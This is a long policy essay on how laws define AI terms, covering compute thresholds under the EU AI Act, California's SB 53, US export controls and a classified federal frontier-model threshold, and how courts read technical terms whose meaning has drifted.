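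Technology-specific drafting also explains only part of this success. The rules single out an artefact, the model, but define it mainly by its ability to perform many different tasks, which is a functional test. Only the compute threshold is technical. Timing also helped, because ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still being negotiated. If OpenAI had released it two years later, legislators would have had to amend the Act after it had passed.

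"Severely outdated" fairly describes how the Act would have treated developers of general-purpose models. It is too strong for the Act as a whole, which would still have covered a hiring tool built on such a model and required chatbots to identify themselves.

### Laws with an expiry date

Under Ohm's technology sunset, a law stays in force but covers less as people change technologies. A statute about telephones, for instance, no longer covers much of what people do once they move to the internet. Legislators who want a deadline can add a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a fixed date unless they renew it. A weaker option is a review clause, which requires someone to examine the law by a certain date but leaves it in force whatever they conclude. The AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to consider each year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending.

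Both clauses suit specific drafting, because wording that closely follows current technology will need checking sooner. Ohm notes that a sunset clause may also win over undecided legislators, because they know they will get to vote on the law again.

The Protect America Act of 2007 removed the distinction between cable and satellite for some foreign surveillance, as the Bush administration had asked. Congress was concerned about the rushed process, so it included a sunset clause that set the Act to expire after 180 days. Legislators extended it briefly, and it expired in February 2008. Surveillance continued because orders already issued could run for up to a year. In July, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which Ohm says took a different textual approach "albeit to the same ends".

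The deadline led to a second debate, and the new law added some safeguards. But the executive kept essentially the power it had wanted, and Congress has since extended the new law's own expiry date several times. The Protect America Act was also neutrally worded, so sunset clauses are not limited to laws with specific wording.

### When legislatures don't return

The main objection to specific drafting is that most laws have no sunset clause and legislatures seldom revise them in time. Congress kept the distinction between cable and satellite for almost 30 years. It has left its 1991 definition of an automatic telephone dialling system unchanged, even though the Supreme Court's 2021 reading excludes most modern equipment. Ohm concedes that technology-neutral laws last longer and warns against treating specificity as a principle in itself.

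The EU has been quicker with the AI Act. Less than two years after the Act entered into force, legislators amended it to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, so a legislature that revisits a law promptly may loosen it as well as update it.

Supporters of specific drafting reply that vague rules also become outdated, but less visibly. When the Federal Communications Commission applied the 1994 wiretapping law to the internet, no word in the law became obsolete, so nothing in the text showed that its reach had changed. The change was still visible outside the text, because the Commission acted in a public proceeding. Libraries and universities understood the change well enough to challenge it in court, but they did not get a new vote in Congress.

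This reply works better for named devices than for numbers. When people switch from telephones to the internet, investigators soon find that a telephone statute no longer gives them the authority they need. A compute threshold continues to operate even if it comes to cover ordinary models and miss dangerous ones, so nobody has to ask the legislature for a new one.

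## The case for definitions that officials can update

When a compute threshold comes to cover the wrong models, someone has to notice and have the power to change it. Some drafters therefore want the legislature to set a rule's purpose in the statute and give officials standing authority to revise the technical details. Koops, for example, advises putting concrete, regularly reviewed rules beneath a general statute.

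*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that Congress can combine the advantages of statutes and agency rules by writing a general definition and authorising an agency to add a more detailed one. Agencies work faster and know the subject better, as Meyers and colleagues also argued, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court.

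President Biden's 2023 order on AI described a "dual-use foundation model" in general terms, as a broadly trained model that performs well at tasks posing serious security risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It told the Commerce Department to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions under which companies would have to report to the government. Until the department did so, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce proposed reporting rules in September 2024 but hadn't finished them when President Trump rescinded the order four months later, so it never replaced the interim thresholds.

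Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". Without it, they expect a law to stop covering what its drafters intended, and they think it could become either too broad or too narrow. Legislators hesitate, they explain, because companies can't plan around a definition that may change without warning, an agency might stretch a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots, and officials may not know enough to update the definition well. Their remedies include reviews on a fixed timetable, a reviewer with access to experts, and a purpose clause that would limit future versions of the definition to, for example, models that are the most advanced of their time in at least one domain.

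California's legislature passed such a system in SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to LegiPlex, a state agency would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of a "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force. The bill also exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train, and only the legislature could have changed that figure. The bill's text let the agency change the compute threshold, although Arnold and Bernardo later wrote that the final bill had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. Their description fits only the cost figure.

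### How the European Commission can change its threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(3) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. "Shall" makes this a duty, but the Commission largely decides when a change is necessary.

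The European Commission's *Article 97* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states. When it adopts the act, it simultaneously notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. The act enters into force if neither objects, and can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

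The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can revoke it at any time, although delegated acts already in force would remain valid.

The AI Act does not let the Commission use this procedure to update the definition of an "AI system". Article 97 lists every provision under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. The list includes the rules on high-risk uses and on technical documentation, and the July 2026 amendment added two more provisions. It does not include Article 3, which defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model".

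The mistake may come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which defined AI partly through an annex of techniques and would have let the Commission amend that annex. Legislators removed both the annex and the power to amend it. The Commission can publish guidelines on what "AI system" means, but only the legislators can change the wording. The EU treaties would make it difficult to give the Commission a broader power anyway, because they let it amend only the non-essential elements of a law.

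The Commission has been slow to use the power it has. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments on 18 September about its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising it.

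An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, even though the figure dated from 2023 and experts and governments had asked for an update.

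The old figure of 10^25 was still in place when the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules began on 2 August 2026. It had not changed later that month, and no delegated act changing it seems to have followed. Even if the Commission had adopted one at the start of December, the change would normally have taken effect no earlier than March 2027.

There are reasonable arguments for waiting to update the threshold. A company that has started a training run wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes, and a threshold that changed every few months would lose much of the certainty that makes numbers attractive. But Article 51(3) sets no date by which the Commission must review the figure or explain why it hasn't changed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the Commission has chosen to wait or just hasn't made a decision.

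### California's annual review

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department then recommends whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.14*).

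The section also sets a goal for each definition. "Frontier model", for example, should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. If a federal law or regulation adopts its own definition, the department must align its recommendations with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

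The department then reports to the legislature, and the definitions change only if the legislature passes a new law. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators replaced that power with the department's recommendations. That account doesn't explain why, but the change directly addresses the fear of agency overreach that Arnold and Bernardo describe.

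It also makes the process much slower. A California statute passed in an ordinary session normally takes effect the following January, so a recommendation made at the end of 2026 would probably change nothing before 2028. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, which prefers SB 53 to the vetoed bill, says the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, likewise treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape California's approach for years.

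### References to another text "as amended"

A legislature can also let a definition change by referring to a text that somebody else maintains, but whether later changes apply depends on the wording of the reference. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court explained that a statute that cites another provision by section number normally adopts that provision as it stood when the citing statute was enacted. A statute that refers to a general body of law normally adopts that law as it stands when a question arises. Drafters who cite a particular section but want later changes to apply can add "as amended".

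Many laws borrow the federal definition of AI. If Congress revised that definition, a statute that cited only its section number would probably keep the 2021 wording, while one that added "as amended" would follow the revision. Two laws could then cite the same section of the US Code but define AI differently.

A legislature could also define a term by referring to the latest version of a technical standard. Some states already use such open-ended references in rules about how companies behave. Colorado's 2024 AI law gave companies some legal protection for following the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and Texas used similar wording in 2025. By contrast, a US federal agency that incorporates a published standard into a regulation adopts only the edition it names, and must act again to adopt a later one.

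An open-ended reference to an outside body's definition lets the statute's meaning change without another vote, which is both its main advantage and the main objection to it. The outside body may revise its text for reasons unrelated to the statute, and its members may not know that a statute relies on it. Some state courts have rejected laws that adopted a private organisation's future standards, because the legislature had handed lawmaking power to people outside government.

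### Limits on computer exports

US export controls provide a much longer record of officials revising a technical number. Since the Cold War the government has required licences to export powerful computers to certain countries, and has had to keep redefining "powerful". In the 1990s officials measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, whereas the training compute in AI laws is a total number of operations.

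In 1995, the Clinton administration announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers, the third of which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Sales above a set limit to civilian buyers in those countries needed a licence. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush then raised that limit five times.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
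| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose about 27-fold in a little over six years, equivalent to doubling every 16 months. Congress could hardly have passed a new statute each time. However, officials left the limit unchanged for almost four years and then changed it three times in 14 months.

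Congress tried to keep some control. A 1997 law required companies to notify the government before exporting computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. Meanwhile, ordinary computers reached the restricted performance levels. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as powerful enough to fall under the export controls.

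The General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor, objected for a different reason. In 2002 it found that the Bush administration had not adequately justified its latest increase, because its report to Congress did not fully examine the military uses of the newly released computers or the effect on national security. Officials had kept the threshold close to the market by updating it often, but they had not shown that it still served the purpose of the controls.

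The measure itself was also becoming less useful, because buyers could connect many cheap computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a restricted machine. The auditors had raised this problem by 2000, but the Commerce Department did not replace MTOPS until April 2006, by which time it had revised the limit five times. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, started with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, which officials had raised to 29 by 2018. An AI regulator that can change only a compute threshold could likewise keep raising it after compute had stopped being a good guide to a model's abilities. Article 51(3) gives the European Commission somewhat more flexibility by letting it add benchmarks and indicators.

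Officials can also tighten a definition quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later the department dropped the connection test and wrote new performance criteria that covered those versions.

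Export controls may be unusually well suited to updating. US law gives the president wide discretion over them and exempts them from most of the procedures that slow ordinary regulations. Computer makers also had a strong commercial reason to complain whenever the limit fell behind. AI developers have the same reason to ask for a higher threshold, but no industry stands to profit from asking for a lower one.

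### A threshold that the public can't see

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives officials even more freedom. It uses the term "covered frontier model" without defining it, and gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination after consulting other officials.

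The designation affects who sees a model first. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

An official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework but wouldn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same in mid-October and listed which models the framework covers as an open question. The law firm Paul, Weiss had warned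 in July that the public might never see the benchmarks, because they would be classified.

Developers therefore can't apply the test themselves. The hightechir newsletter's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that a company must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. It also argues that companies will feel pressure to take part because the government helps decide who gets early access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

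There may be good reasons for secrecy. If the government published its test of hacking ability, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers when appropriate, and it does not penalise companies that stay out. These points reasonably answer the complaint about uncertainty while the programme is voluntary. They would be much weaker if the government later attached compulsory duties to the same term, because a company could then break a rule whose limits it could not look up.

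Secrecy also prevents anybody outside government from checking the definition for drift. The NSA could raise the threshold each month to match the newest models, or never change it, and researchers couldn't tell which. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the standard independently. The centres could then catch errors while the test stayed secret, though this would take some extra time.

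### What *Loper Bright* left to agencies

A president can create a voluntary programme by order, but compulsory duties for companies generally need a statute. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Loper Bright* did not rule out letting agencies define a statute's terms, although Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), the handbook that includes Garcia and Tursman's chapters, says that since the ruling lawmakers "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

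The case concerned herring fishermen who objected to paying for the government observers on their boats. The statute was unclear about who should pay, and lower courts had deferred to the agency's reading under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that the Supreme Court overruled in deciding the case.

Chief Justice John Roberts nevertheless wrote for the majority that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the authority to give meaning to a particular term. One of his examples is a law that requires companies to report nuclear defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. When Congress has delegated in this way, a court must determine the limits of the agency's authority and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

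Congress could therefore still define "frontier model" in statute as a foundation model that meets technical criteria set by the Secretary of Commerce. The handbook's warning applies only to drafters who leave a term vague and count on judges to defer.

Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt a new reading of an old word when technology changed, and courts would often accept it. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, and that an agency's view may be especially useful to judges if it dates from that time and has stayed the same. Courts will therefore give little weight to an agency's reading of an undefined term if that reading changes every two years. But an agency with express power to revise a threshold can do so as often as the statute permits, provided it gives good reasons. *Loper Bright* concerns federal courts and agencies, so it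 does not prevent California from giving a state agency similar powers.

Express delegation doesn't remove every legal risk. The Institute for Law & AI identifies two other challenges to an agency definition of "frontier AI". Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. A statute that names the term and the agency should largely meet that requirement. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress must give the agency an intelligible principle to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on that ground since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. A purpose clause of the kind Arnold and Bernardo recommend would help meet this requirement too, because it states what the agency's definition is for.

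### A dynamic federal definition

In August 2026 Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposed an express delegation of this kind in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, to write and regularly update a definition of frontier models. CAISI would consult the private sector and base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. She argues that fixed compute thresholds will soon cover far more models than legislators intended, while missing smaller models that inherit the abilities of larger ones.

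The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed number, so the standard rises as those models improve, without officials having to amend it. But somebody has to test each model and decide which others to compare it with. A company usually can't do that before training, but it can estimate its compute in advance. This is why the AI Act combines the comparison with a numerical presumption, and a definition from CAISI would probably need something similar.

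The proposal also depends on wording that Congress has yet to write. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a definition from CAISI would bind companies only if a statute gave it that effect. Such a definition could also influence state law, since California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with federal definitions where it can. A single federal revision might then lead to changes in several frontier laws, which would limit the divergence between them that worries Lopes Maldonado but would also spread any mistake in the revision.

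### Democratic control

When officials redefine "frontier model", they decide which companies have legal duties, and opponents of this power think elected representatives should make that choice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order as part of a shift of decisions about access to AI models from open politics to national security.

Defenders of updating can answer that coverage also changes when a threshold stays fixed. As more companies train large models, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will bring dozens of models under the systemic-risk rules, a result nobody in the European Parliament voted for. A legislature that delegates has at least chosen who should respond to such changes and for what purpose.

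How well this answer works depends on the controls on officials' power. The European Parliament has some control, though limited, over a public decision. It can block a new threshold with a majority of all its members, but it can't amend the Commission's figure. California's legislature has kept full control by accepting only advice. The objection is strongest against the June order, because Congress has no formal part in setting the threshold and voters can't judge a test they aren't allowed to read.

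The record so far suggests that inaction by officials is at least as common a problem as overreach. The Commission has no deadline for using its power to change its threshold, and California's Department of Technology can't change anything, though it does have a deadline. SB 1047 would have given one agency both the power to make changes and a deadline, with a default figure in case the agency did nothing.

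## The case for letting legal and research meanings differ

Because updating a legal term takes so much effort, some scholars ask whether it needs to follow research usage at all. Lawmakers use a term to establish who owes what to whom, while researchers use it to build a system or explain its behaviour, so the same word can mean different things in the two fields without either being wrong.

### Three purposes for a definition

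Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI without trying to find a correct one. It distinguishes three purposes for which people want definitions. The technological purpose is that of researchers who want to build AI and need to settle which techniques belong to their field and what it is aiming at. The sociotechnical purpose is that of scholars who study AI's effects on society from outside, together with the companies that make it and the chips, data and labour they use. The regulatory purpose is that of regulators, who need a category they can attach duties to.

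An engineer may use "frontier model" for whichever models currently score best on benchmarks, and an economist may use it for models that only a few companies can afford to train. A legislature needs a test that a company can apply before training starts, so it may choose a compute threshold. These definitions will cover overlapping but different sets of models, and each may be right for its own purpose.

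Maas also cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's criteria for a good legal definition. The definition should be precise, understandable, practicable, flexible, and neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. Matching research usage is not one of the criteria, though a familiar meaning can make a definition easier to understand.

Lawmakers who wanted to follow research usage would often find several usages. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, for example, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) points out that the exact meaning of "robustness" in AI research depends on the context. An image classifier may handle blurry photographs well but fail when someone alters a few pixels to deceive it. The paper proposes specifying which aspect of performance must hold up and against what kind of disturbance.

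A legal meaning must still serve the law's goal. Maas warns of "governance misspecification", in which a legal term stands in for a goal and then stops matching it. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Matching the engineers' use of "orbit" exactly would not have closed this gap, because the treaty banned only one way of having a weapon in space. A compute threshold that covers the wrong models fails in the same way. Engineers and lawyers agree on what a FLOP is, so giving the term a separate legal meaning would not fix the threshold.

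### Transparency as a means

The most detailed argument that law and research need different meanings concerns "transparency". *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) compares the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act with explainable AI (XAI), the research field that develops methods for explaining what AI systems do. Two of the three work in informatics and one in law, all at the University of Edinburgh.

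XAI researchers mostly treat transparency as a property of an algorithm. A simple linear regression that predicts a country's population from past figures is transparent because a reasonably skilled person can follow how the data led to the prediction, whereas a neural network with millions of parameters is not. On this view, transparency is an end in itself, and a researcher needs to do nothing more once the algorithm is understandable.

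The Act, by contrast, treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability and human rights. Whether a system is transparent in this sense depends on the people around it and what they need to do. Gyevnar and colleagues note that a regression's weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. A bank could therefore make its algorithm fully transparent by giving a rejected loan applicant every weight, and the applicant would still not know how to challenge the decision.

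Different purposes may also call for different information. In their terms, a trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output as correct, while an accountable system lets people work out whom to blame when an output is wrong.

They call the mismatch the "transparency gap" and consider some misunderstanding between the fields inevitable. They draw on systems theory, a school of sociology that describes law as "cognitively open but normatively closed", meaning that lawyers take in facts and concepts from outside but decide by legal rules what follows from them. In their example, a scientist's list of the causes of a car crash could include the weather, the driver's mood and the invention of the car, whereas a court looks for causes that somebody should answer for. They write that the law "cannot but distort" the technical concepts it borrows if it is to keep its own logic.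 They accept that some technology laws are simply incompetent but think unavoidable misunderstanding is much more common. They argue this from theory and did not survey actual laws.

Computer scientists had criticised many of the draft Act's requirements as ineffective or infeasible. Gyevnar and colleagues answer that the critics had mistaken legal aims for engineering instructions. They advise XAI researchers to ask which design choices help or hinder the kind of transparency the law is meant to achieve, and to anticipate how lawyers will interpret or misinterpret technical concepts. For example, if people are entitled to an explanation from a human official, they should keep that entitlement when an AI system replaces the official. A researcher who started from that entitlement would find out what a person needs to know to contest the decision before choosing an explanation method.

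The paper also identifies practical problems that neither field had dealt with:

- An explanation tool may itself meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Gyevnar and colleagues want assessors to treat the tool and the system it explains as one unit, because a tool tested out of context will give misleading results.
- The draft didn't say how to check the effect of explanations on users, although a wrong explanation is arguably worse than none. It was also unclear whether a company that improved its explanation tool would have to get the whole system certified again, which might discourage improvements.
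- XAI researchers had concentrated on algorithms and neglected training data, which the Act regulates closely. The paper suggests methods that would show how the properties of a dataset affect a system's behaviour.

Gyevnar and colleagues warn that regulators who adopt the narrow technical meaning may accept a chart of feature weights and leave wider harms unaddressed. They also warn that legislators may demand the impossible if they expect too much of XAI. For example, the 2021 draft would have required the people overseeing a high-risk system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, which they call surely impossible for opaque models. The final Act changed this to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations.

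This defence of the gap is weaker than it first seems. The paper's first recommendation is that lawmakers and researchers define transparency, interpretability and explainability clearly, which would be odd advice if the difference were harmless. The two positions are consistent only if lawmakers may keep their own meaning but have to tell engineers that it differs from the technical one. The final AI Act does this only in part, since it explains "transparency" in a recital but does not define it in its article of definitions.

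### Laws that leave AI undefined

Some lawyers would go further and often leave AI out of the definitions. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because the technologies vary so much and change so fast. Even careful definitions soon become too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They fear that California's law on automated social media accounts defined "bot" so broadly that it might cover somebody with a smartphone. Federal vehicle safety standards were too narrow, because they assumed that only humans can drive.

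Kominers (2019), in *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke*, takes another example from their article. A 1980s cybersecurity statute covered "federal interest computers", and its drafters didn't foresee how many household objects would contain a computer. A surprising number of refrigerators now technically meet the definition.

Casey and Lemley propose three approaches, in order of preference. First, laws should regulate behaviour rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". Second, where a law must distinguish robots from other entities, courts should decide case by case, using six functional criteria. They call this approach Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. Third, if a definition is unavoidable, regulators should write it, and it should be short-lived.

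Congress had already tried something like the first option. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 targeted software that buys up concert tickets for resale. As Kominers explains, it restricts getting around the protections on ticket websites and doesn't define "scalper bot". The law therefore doesn't need a new definition when a new kind of bot appears.

But the meanings of verbs can change too. Self-driving cars have made the meaning of "drive" about as uncertain as that of "driver". Case-by-case decisions also come too late for a company that wants to know its duties before it builds something. The last option has become harder in the United States since *Loper Bright*, because Congress would have to expressly delegate the power to define the term.

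Nicholas Garcia reaches a similar but milder conclusion in "When Not to Define AI", the closing essay of the Aspen Digital handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026). He asks drafters to check whether their law's aim depends on a system being AI. Like AEI, he points out that a law can often address harms such as discrimination and deception directly. He sees drafters' constant trouble with the boundaries of AI as a sign that the category is unstable, rather than that drafters lack skill.

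His alternative is to regulate conduct, harm and responsibility, and where possible to set a law's scope with companion terms such as "consequential decision" alone. A law on consequential hiring decisions would then cover spreadsheet formulas and neural networks alike. The handbook has some evidence that such wording lasts. After ChatGPT appeared, drafters felt pressure to revise definitions that relied on AI's capabilities, but the definition of "automated decision system" in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill of 2019 and 2022, needed no update. Congress passed neither version, so no company has tested the definition by trying to fall outside it.

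One of Garcia's own examples suggests that rules about conduct can also favour a particular technology. Early internet copyright law required intermediaries to remove infringing material when they received a notice. This requirement suited large central platforms far better than peer-to-peer networks, because legislators could more easily see those platforms and hold them responsible.

Garcia accepts that many laws need definitions. The clearest cases are laws that apply before anyone has done harm. A legislature that wants developers to test powerful models before release has to say which models it means, because the verb "test" doesn't identify them.

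### Two meanings of "accuracy"

Engineers usually have to carry out legal duties, even when lawyers use a word differently. Many shared words cause no trouble. Fieldfisher's *Law and AI* (2026), a law firm's glossary of terms that lawyers and data scientists use differently, includes "sentence", but nobody will confuse a prison term with a string of words. Words with closer meanings are riskier. A judge's bias is prejudice, while a model's bias may be either unfair treatment or a purely statistical error. An engineer could therefore honestly report having reduced bias without reducing the unfairness.

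"Accuracy" is a good test case because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of it. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, but the Commission meant something else. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites a request to the European standards bodies in which the Commission describes accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns readers not to confuse this with "statistical accuracy".

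They illustrate the difference with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. If 1,000 people use such an app and two have the disease, the program that always says no is right 998 times. It is 99.8% accurate but finds neither patient. A second program that finds both patients but wrongly alarms 20 healthy people is right 980 times, so it is 98% accurate. An engineer who took the Act's "accuracy" in the machine-learning sense would choose the first program, which is useless for the task.

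Few engineers would make so crude a mistake with cancer, but a company could more easily make the subtler one of reporting a single overall score that counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that compliance will become superficial testing of this sort, because researchers mostly evaluate models to compare them, not to decide whether one is safe to use. This is still a prediction, since the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and no provider has yet had to comply with them. Careful readers will also have some help, because the Act requires providers to list and justify their metrics and to report accuracy for the relevant groups of people.

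Defenders of separate meanings can reply that a different word, or a good example, would easily prevent the mistake. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried both. Data protection law gives "accuracy" yet another meaning, that personal data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) therefore reserves "accuracy" for the legal principle and uses "statistical accuracy" for how often an AI system is right. It also gives the example of an inbox where 90% of the messages are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine email.

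A company doesn't break the accuracy principle just because its system sometimes guesses wrongly about people, but its records should show that these are guesses, not facts. The ICO also tells companies to weigh false positives and false negatives by their effects. For example, CV-screening software wastes an interview when it wrongly accepts a candidate, but denies someone the chance of a job when it wrongly rejects them.

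When the ICO consulted on generative AI in 2024, the law firm Cripps responded that the ICO's explanation of how statistical accuracy differs from the accuracy principle was "not sufficiently clear". Cripps also feared that developers might release inaccurate models with lengthy disclaimers rather than put much effort into improving them. This is only one response, but it came from lawyers, who should already understand the legal meaning.

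Where the explanation appears also matters. The Commission made nearly the same distinction as the ICO, but in its formal request to the standards bodies, a document few developers will read. More of them will read the European standard on accuracy and robustness now in preparation, and a worked example there would probably prevent the crude mistake. The example would not show a company how many false alarms are acceptable for each melanoma found. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to leave that choice to the provider, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act.

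## How courts read a technical term after its meaning has changed

Courts settle disputes between companies and regulators over what a statute covers, so judges might be able to deal with drift on their own by reading an old word in a way that suits new technology. The four views on drafting rest on different assumptions about how far judges will go. Supporters of technology-neutral definitions count on judges to apply general words to new techniques. Ohm's "technology sunset" works only if judges refuse to stretch specific words. People who want officials to update definitions doubt that courts can deal with drift, and people who accept separate legal and research meanings need judges to keep the two apart.

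Legal philosophers have long disagreed about how to read a statutory term whose meaning has changed. Matczak's *A Theory that Beats the Theory* describes a static approach, in which a word keeps the meaning it had when the legislature enacted it, and a dynamic one, in which judges may apply the current meaning. US federal courts now mostly follow the static approach. The EU's Court of Justice has more freedom, but it doesn't always adopt scientists' usage.

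### The American rules

Judges apply a statutory definition even when it conflicts with ordinary speech. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an employee who had told senior managers about suspected securities violations lost his job and sued under a law protecting whistleblowers. The law defined a whistleblower as somebody who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he hadn't done. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, even though most people would call him a whistleblower.

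Courts occasionally let a term's ordinary meaning limit its statutory definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under a law implementing the chemical weapons treaty because she put irritant chemicals on the door knob and letterbox of her husband's lover. The chemicals arguably met the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would normally describe them that way and partly because Congress hadn't clearly meant to take over local crime from the states. A company whose spreadsheet met a very broad definition of AI could try a similar argument, but it probably wouldn't succeed often.

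Courts generally give an undefined statutory term the ordinary meaning it had when the statute was enacted. In *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which exempts "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. Dominic Oliveira drove a truck for New Prime as an independent contractor. Many lawyers today would say a contractor has no contract of employment, but the justices found from old dictionaries, statutes and court decisions that in 1925 the phrase covered any agreement to perform work. Oliveira therefore did not have to take his pay dispute to arbitration. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned, in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, that if judges could "freely invest old statutory terms with new meanings", they would risk amending laws outside the procedure the Constitution sets.

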